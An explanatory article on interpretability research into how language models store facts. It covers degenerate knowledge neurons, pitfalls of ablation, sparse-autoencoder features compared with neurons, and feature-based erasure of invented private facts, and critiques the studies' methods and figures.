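One neuron can serve several facts, and more than one set of neurons may be able to produce the same fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) call these sets degenerate knowledge neurons in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. (This is the group behind *The Knowledge Microscope*, not Chen, Dejl and Toni.) In biology, degeneracy means that different structures can perform the same function while also having functions of their own.

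Their example is a fact with ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 hardly changes the answer's probability, and neither does suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five lowers it a lot. Let $N$ be all the knowledge neurons of a fact and $P(X)$ the probability of the right answer when only the neurons in $X$ remain active out of $N$. A group $D$ is degenerate if

$$P(N) - P(N \setminus S) \le T_{low} \quad \text{for every smaller group } S \text{ within } D$$

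$$P(N) - P(N \setminus D) > T_{high}$$

Chen and colleagues searched only for pairs of neurons because the number of possible subsets doubles with each added neuron, and ten neurons already have 1,024. They suppressed each neuron alone, selected those whose suppression made little difference, and then suppressed these two at a time. They reported degenerate pairs in BERT, GPT-2 and two multilingual models.

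Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, removed the limit of two. They define the distance between two neurons in adjacent layers as $1/|w|$, where $w$ is the weight that connects them, so strongly connected neurons are close together. For neurons further apart, they add up the distances along the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. They then raise a threshold from zero and join neurons whose distance is below it. A cluster that forms at a threshold of 2 and merges with another at 10 has a persistence of 8. The method keeps the most persistent clusters, provided that each alone gives the right answer a high enough probability.

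The researchers acknowledge that this measure of distance is a simplification. A transformer has no single weight between two MLP neurons, because one writes to the residual stream and the other reads from it, with an attention block in between.

In GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, the answer's probability fell by less than 20% while at least one cluster was active and by roughly 40% to 60% when all were off. A preprint of the paper, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), gives averages for GPT-2 and compares other ways of grouping the neurons:

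| Grouping method | Fall with some groups off | Fall with all groups off |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent clusters | 9.3% | 55.6% |
| K-means, a standard clustering method | 34.4% | 38.9% |
| Pairs found by the 2023 method | −0.8% | 0.9% |

The pairs did not show the pattern that defines degeneracy, since suppressing both neurons lowered the probability by only 0.9%. The evidence for degeneracy therefore comes from the larger clusters.

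That evidence has weaknesses too. In the preprint, a cluster had to give the right answer a probability of at least 0.3 on its own, so the method selects clusters that can keep the answer likely when the others are off. One entry for K-means is also 118.1%, but a probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so the researchers may have counted some increases as falls.

The sudden drop at the end does not prove that the clusters can replace one another, either. Suppose three clusters each add 3 units to the right answer's lead over its only rival, and the right answer would be 2 units behind without them. Switching them off one at a time gives leads of 7, 4, 1 and −2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.999, 0.98, 0.73 and 0.12. The largest drop in probability comes last even though every cluster adds the same amount to the lead. Measuring the lead instead would distinguish the two cases,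 because if the clusters could replace one another, the lead would stay nearly unchanged until the last one was switched off.

Degeneracy also requires that each set take part in other facts. Both papers assert this, but their main experiments do not test other facts after suppressing one set. The closest evidence comes from retraining. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on new, deliberately false answers, 82% of the degenerate neurons were among those that changed most, compared with 52% of knowledge neurons and 0.6% of random neurons. But the retraining used the same questions with a later date, so the result does not show that degenerate neurons play a role in unrelated facts.

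### What redundancy hides from ablation

If degeneracy is real, ablating one set can make a function look unnecessary. In an invented example, sets A and B can each produce "Paris", but only A can produce "Rome" and only B can produce "Madrid":

| Neurons set to zero | "Paris" for France | "Rome" for Italy | "Madrid" for Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
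| B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A researcher who switched off only A would conclude that A is specialised for Italy and has almost nothing to do with France. Only switching off both sets shows that the model needs one of them for "Paris". But the joint ablation would also be misleading on its own, because it removes all three answers and looks like the loss of every capital, so the researcher needs all four rows.

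Redundancy can hide a general-purpose function in the same way. Qin and colleagues would have missed the general-purpose function of their four critical neurons if they had switched off only one at a time.

Joint ablation quickly requires a lot of compute, since twenty sets of neurons form 190 pairs but more than a million combinations. Trained masks avoid testing every combination but don't show which neurons can replace each other, so testing every combination is more informative when there are only a few suspected sets.

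### How researchers obtain features

Features could be a better unit than neurons if researchers can find them in a trained model. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a vector of activations $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat h = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets it to 0 unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a feature's direction. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$, plus a penalty for every feature whose activation is not 0. In the main experiments of *The Knowledge Microscope*, the autoencoders had four times as many features as a layer has MLP neurons, or 36,864 per layer in Gemma-2 2B.

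Chen and colleagues compared features with neurons on the ParaRel facts that Dai and colleagues had used. They took features from the MLP activations and from the residual stream, both after the attention block and after the MLP block. They selected the features whose activation was more than 30% of the highest, and selected neurons by a version of integrated gradients. To ablate a feature, they set its entry in $f$ to zero and replaced $h$ with the resulting reconstruction. The right answer's probability fell by these averages:

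| Units set to zero | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the stream after the MLP block | 85% | 84% |
| Features of the MLP activations | 73% | 78% |
| Features of the stream after attention | 42% | 55% |
| Neurons | 45% | 43% |

Features of the MLP activations are the fairest comparison with neurons, because the residual stream also contains the outputs of attention and earlier layers. These features had a clearly larger effect than neurons, but these figures do not measure effects on other facts or ordinary text.

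Reconstruction may also cause part of the fall. An autoencoder never reproduces $h$ exactly, and the method discards the error $h - \hat h$ along with the feature. Suppose reconstruction alone lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.60, and removing a feature lowers it further to 0.32. The measured fall is 60%, but removing the feature lowers the reconstructed probability by only 47%. Adding the error back to the stream would isolate the feature's effect. Zeroing a neuron involves no reconstruction, so the comparison favours features to an unknown extent.

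### Specificity and erasure

To test specificity, Chen and colleagues chose five relations, including official languages and employers. They gave the models sets of 2,591 facts in which the share from these relations rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and recorded the activations of the relations' associated features and neurons. The features' average activation rose with the share. The neurons were already active at 0%, and their average activation changed little between 60% and 100%.

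However, neurons did respond to the relations. The difference between the 0% and 100% conditions was 5.0 to 6.9 standard deviations for neurons and 11.4 to 12.2 for features. The test measures activity, which favours features because the researchers had selected them by activation and the neurons by attribution. It doesn't measure the effect of an ablation. It also covers groups of relations, so it doesn't show that a feature is specific to one fact.

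The erasure experiment did measure side effects. The researchers taught the models 1,500 invented facts, such as people's phone numbers and home addresses, then tried to erase them by setting weights in $W_{down}$ to zero. For neurons, they zeroed whole columns. For features, they used each feature's direction to choose which weights to zero. The approximate results were:

| Measure | Features | Neurons |
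|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing on an erased fact | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Chance of failing when the question has another wording | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Chance of answering an unrelated question correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Feature-based erasure worked better on all four measures. If the models could answer most of the unrelated questions beforehand, removing the neurons for private facts destroyed much of the models' other factual knowledge. Perplexity changed far less, which suggests that factual questions relied on these neurons more than ordinary text did. The size of the difference is unclear because the chart labels the change in perplexity as a percentage while the formula gives a fraction, so the rise for neurons could be 30% or 0.3%.

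It is also unclear whether the experiment compared features with neurons. Chen and colleagues describe their method as zeroing individual weights, but their formula sets a whole column of $W_{down}$ to zero, which switches off an MLP neuron. If their code did the same, the experiment compared two ways of choosing which neurons to switch off. The better results would then show that a feature's direction is a good guide to which neurons to remove together.

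### Whether features depend on the autoencoder

One argument for using neurons as the unit is that they are part of the model, whereas features come from an autoencoder, a second network that someone has to train. From the same activations, one autoencoder might produce a single feature for France and another might produce separate features for French cities and French food. A feature might therefore look specialised because of the size and sparsity penalty chosen for the autoencoder. Chen and colleagues accept that features are not natural units of the model and are hard to translate back into its weights.

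They argue that the autoencoder's size matters little. When they made it two, four or eight times as large, 88% to 94% of the active features were in the positions expected from the smallest version. This result is hard to interpret because the order of features in an autoencoder is arbitrary. Reordering the features along with their weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so features with the same meaning need not have matching positions in two separately trained autoencoders. Comparing the features' directions, or the texts that activate them, would be a better test.

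The paper is also not entirely clear about which autoencoders it used. The main text describes pretrained autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma-2 models, but an appendix gives settings for training new ones with a different activation function.

### The distinction between sets or directions

Superposition also makes "general-purpose" ambiguous for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron takes part in 1,000 unrelated features, each present on 0.01% of tokens. Switching it off could affect up to 10% of tokens, in every kind of text. The neuron would then meet a definition of general-purpose based on harm across unrelated inputs, even though it has only many narrow functions. Checking which tokens become harder to predict could distinguish it from a grammar neuron, because the harm from switching off a grammar neuron should be concentrated on determiners or verb endings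 rather than scattered over unrelated topics.

The question has a clearer answer for a set of neurons, because researchers can switch off the whole set and see how widely the model's performance suffers. As with trained masks, the result applies to the set as a whole, not to the individual neurons. The set may also not be the fact's only location, since a different set elsewhere in the model might produce the same answer (degeneracy).

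Directions allow a finer distinction than single neurons, because two features can use the same neurons and still be separable. In the example with two neurons, the France direction is specialised although neuron 1 is not. Other directions could be general-purpose, such as one that marks an open quotation or one present on nearly every token. Researchers would therefore still have to distinguish general-purpose features from specialised ones by testing each feature on other facts and on ordinary text, as they do with neurons.

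Some single neurons can still be classified. For example, the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B is specialised, and a neuron that feeds a super weight is general-purpose. Polysemanticity mainly makes it harder to classify the many neurons between these extremes, including those that add moderate support to a fact while also contributing to other predictions.
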